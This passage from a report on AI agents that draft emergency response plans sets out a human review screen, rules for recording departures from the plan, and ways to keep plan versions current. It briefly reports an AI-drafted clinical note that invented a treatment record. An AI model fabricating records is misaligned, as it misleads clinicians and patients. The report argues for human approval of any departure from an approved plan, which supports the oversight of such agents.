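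Independence matters because, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues, a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. An audit of AI-drafted emergency department notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, shows how easily such shared failures can occur. Fifty drafts contained six omissions and one invented item, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the invented item. But when the same doctors wrote notes by hand, they left out the items the drafts had omitted in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers took this to mean that the items were unimportant. They may be right, but people are unlikely to notice that something is missing if they would have left it out themselves.

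A fixed list helps reviewers notice omissions because every expected item has a place, even when the draft leaves it empty. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries of heart failure patients' records that follow a predefined list and link to the source documents. In a pilot, doctors who relied on these summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. For a planning agent, the plan records can serve as the list.

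There is less support for asking reviewers extra questions before they approve a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained an error (a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps). Before giving a final verdict, one group only clicked "Proceed". A second identified an assumption behind a step, a third considered what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a fourth did both.

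People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than those who considered a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed". After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption group was less accurate than the "Proceed" group. Participants found the question about a failed step more helpful. An agency should test any such question on its own reviewers before counting it as a safeguard.

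Showing alternatives can backfire too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors read radiology cases with one of several forms of advice. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, doctors followed the model's first choice 80.0% of the time if it came in a list of possible diagnoses, compared with 30.6% for a standard answer and 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning. When a planning agent finds a close alternative to its plan, it should therefore point out the fact that separates the two, since a ranked list may only make the first choice look more thorough.

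### A review screen and sequence

The sequence below draws on these findings, but the combination needs testing with the people who will use it.

1. **Confirm the facts.** Unresolved facts come first, each with its source and time, such as "caller, 14:05". The reviewer confirms or corrects each one, or marks it unknown, before seeing any drafted actions.
2. **Confirm the plan.** The screen shows the plan's name and edition, the trigger condition that the incident meets, and the fact that rules out the closest rival.
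3. **Write down the critical actions.** The reviewer spends a minute listing the actions they expect. The software compares this list with the draft but does not send it to the agent.
4. **Compare the plan with the draft.** Every plan record has its own row, in the plan's order, with the source passage on the left and the drafted action on the right. A missing action leaves an empty space as large as the action would have been.
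5. **Decide.** The reviewer approves, corrects or departs from each critical action separately. Routine actions can share one approval.
6. **Sign.** The log records the approver's name, role and time of approval, along with the plan edition. If a fact changes later, the actions that depend on it return for review.

For the invented dengue draft scored earlier, three of the rows in the fourth step would look like this:

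| Plan | Draft | Needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the patient from mosquitoes: hospital, at once | | Critical action missing |
| Investigate the case: municipal institute and district CDC, within 24 hours | Investigate the case: district CDC, within 24 hours | Municipal institute missing |
| | Close the university | No source passage |

An action that the agent marked "not applicable" keeps its row, with the reason in the draft column. If the row were removed, reviewers could miss a required action that the agent had wrongly ruled out.

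Human review takes time. *For the record* cites an average of 4.5 minutes for a clinician to edit one drafted note in a simulation, and a response plan with 20 actions would probably take longer. Review therefore offsets some of the roughly 23 minutes that EpiPlanAgent saves on drafting, but probably not all of them. When time is short, the reviewer can approve and release the critical actions first, then return to the rest.

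### Review and disclosure at a public laboratory

*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) is an example of AI-assisted writing in this field. The team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, studied AI tools for emergency managers on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security. According to the acknowledgements, the laboratory's own generative AI platform helped with portions of the report, and the team reviewed, edited and approved the final content for accuracy and relevance.

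An error in this research report is less likely to hurt anyone directly than an error in a response plan. Most importantly, the disclosure makes the team responsible for the content, but it doesn't say which portions the AI helped with, what the team compared them with or how many errors the team found. A public body that drafts an emergency plan with AI should also publish those details, along with the name of the official who approved the plan. If it uses an agent to apply the plan during an incident, it should keep the incident report, the draft, the corrections and the approval so that investigators can tell the agent's mistakes from the reviewer's.

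### How strictly to follow the plan

The main argument for strict adherence is that organisations depend on each other's actions. If the plan requires the police to inform the coroner, the hospital won't do it. Even a clever local change can leave two teams doing the same job while another job is missed. Strictness also helps with accountability, because an inquiry can compare what people did with a rule that officials approved in advance. One of the managers in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked who would be responsible if a model made a mistake. An approved plan partly answers that question by naming who was supposed to do what.

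A response plan may be out of date, may not cover a new hazard, or may be impossible to carry out with the people and equipment available. Following it exactly could then do harm that an experienced responder would have avoided. FEMA warns against both plans so detailed that people follow them to the letter and plans so general that they give too little direction. It wants a plan to support "insight, creativity and initiative" when events are uncertain.

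FEMA also advises planners to write into the plan any exceptional measures they can foresee needing, such as waiving transport rules or redirecting resources, with clear triggers. This reduces the conflict because an agent can then apply those measures like any other instruction, and nobody has to improvise.

The agent and the responder need different rules for departures that nobody foresaw. FEMA's flexibility relies on people with experience and authority, and a model has no authority to set aside an approved instruction. If it did so on its own, a reviewer would also struggle to tell a reasoned change from a mistake. The agent should draft what the plan requires and list any proposed departure separately, with its reason, for a person to accept or reject.

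The strongest objection to requiring approval is that it can take too long. A firefighter who hears someone inside a burning building can't wait for a manager to fill in a form. The plan should state who may depart from it without approval and in what circumstances, and require a record of any departure afterwards.

### Recording a departure

A useful record lets someone who was not there understand the decision. In this invented example, a flood has made the planned shelter unusable.

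| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Flood plan, 2026 edition, record 14: the city opens the sports hall as a shelter within 2 hours |
| Reason | Impossible: the caretaker reported water in the hall at 15:10 |
| Substitute action | The education office opens the secondary school gym by 17:00 |
| Other changes | The bus company and caterers go to the school, and the press office announces the new address |
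| Approver | The duty emergency manager, by name, at 15:20 |
| End condition | An inspector declares the hall safe |

The person who proposes the departure should copy the rule from the plan instead of paraphrasing it, because people sometimes depart from a rule that the plan doesn't contain. The substitute action needs the same fields as any other action, including a responsible party and a deadline. Without them, "use another building" cancels the original shelter without making anyone responsible for opening a replacement. The "other changes" field is easy to forget, but the changes it covers are where a sensible departure is most likely to cause trouble.

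The automatic checks should then show the sports hall as a recorded departure and still enforce every other rule. In later scoring, the agency should count departures separately. If it counted them as errors, responders would have a reason not to record them, and if it ignored them, it could overlook the agent's omissions among them.

FEMA recommends using after-action reports, which review an operation or exercise, to collect lessons for the next update of the plan. It also suggests checking whether the plan's assumptions still hold. Records of departures can help with both. For each departure, the plan's owner can change the rule, add a branch for similar cases, or keep the rule and explain why the case was unusual. For example, if the sports hall is below the expected flood level, the plan needs another shelter. Several departures from the same rule suggest that the rule is wrong or that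 staff do not understand it.

Until the owner decides, departure records should stay out of the collection the agent searches. Otherwise, the agent might find the record during a later flood and send people to the school even though the sports hall is dry.

### Keeping the plans and tests current

When a new edition of the plan arrives, the agency has to remove the old one from the agent's collection, along with its summaries, extracts and stored search results. Version labels on the plan records make these easier to find. The agency should keep the old edition in an archive that the agent can't search, because investigators may later need to check what the agent was using on a particular day. It should also set a time for the switch. If an incident is under way, the person in charge needs to decide whether to finish under the old edition or switch to the new one, since mixing the two could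 leave a task unassigned.

The agency can also use a new edition of the plan to run the altered-plan test without inventing a change. It can choose a rule that has changed, such as a deadline cut from 48 hours to 24, and run an incident that triggers it.

Changes to the software need testing too, even when the plans stay the same:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| One plan record | Incidents that should and should not trigger it, and the search for conflicts with other plans |
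| A new edition | All incidents for that plan, including tests of the changed rules |
| The agent's model or prompt | Every test incident, several times each |
| The search software or its settings | Incidents with missing facts, several applicable plans or no applicable plan |
| The model judge | Drafts that experts have already passed or failed, to check its thresholds |

A supplier may change a hosted model without changing its name. Chanda and colleagues used an open-weight model in their study of doctors partly because a clinic can run it on its own computers and keep the same version. An agency that uses a hosted model should ask for a fixed version, or run the same small set of incidents through the model every week and check the drafts for unexplained changes.

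Few people should be able to edit the collection. The plan's owner approves the content, a second person loads it, and the software logs both names with the old and new text. Developers can correct a technical fault, but any change of wording goes back to the owner. The agent should have read-only access. These controls also make tampering harder to do and easier to detect.
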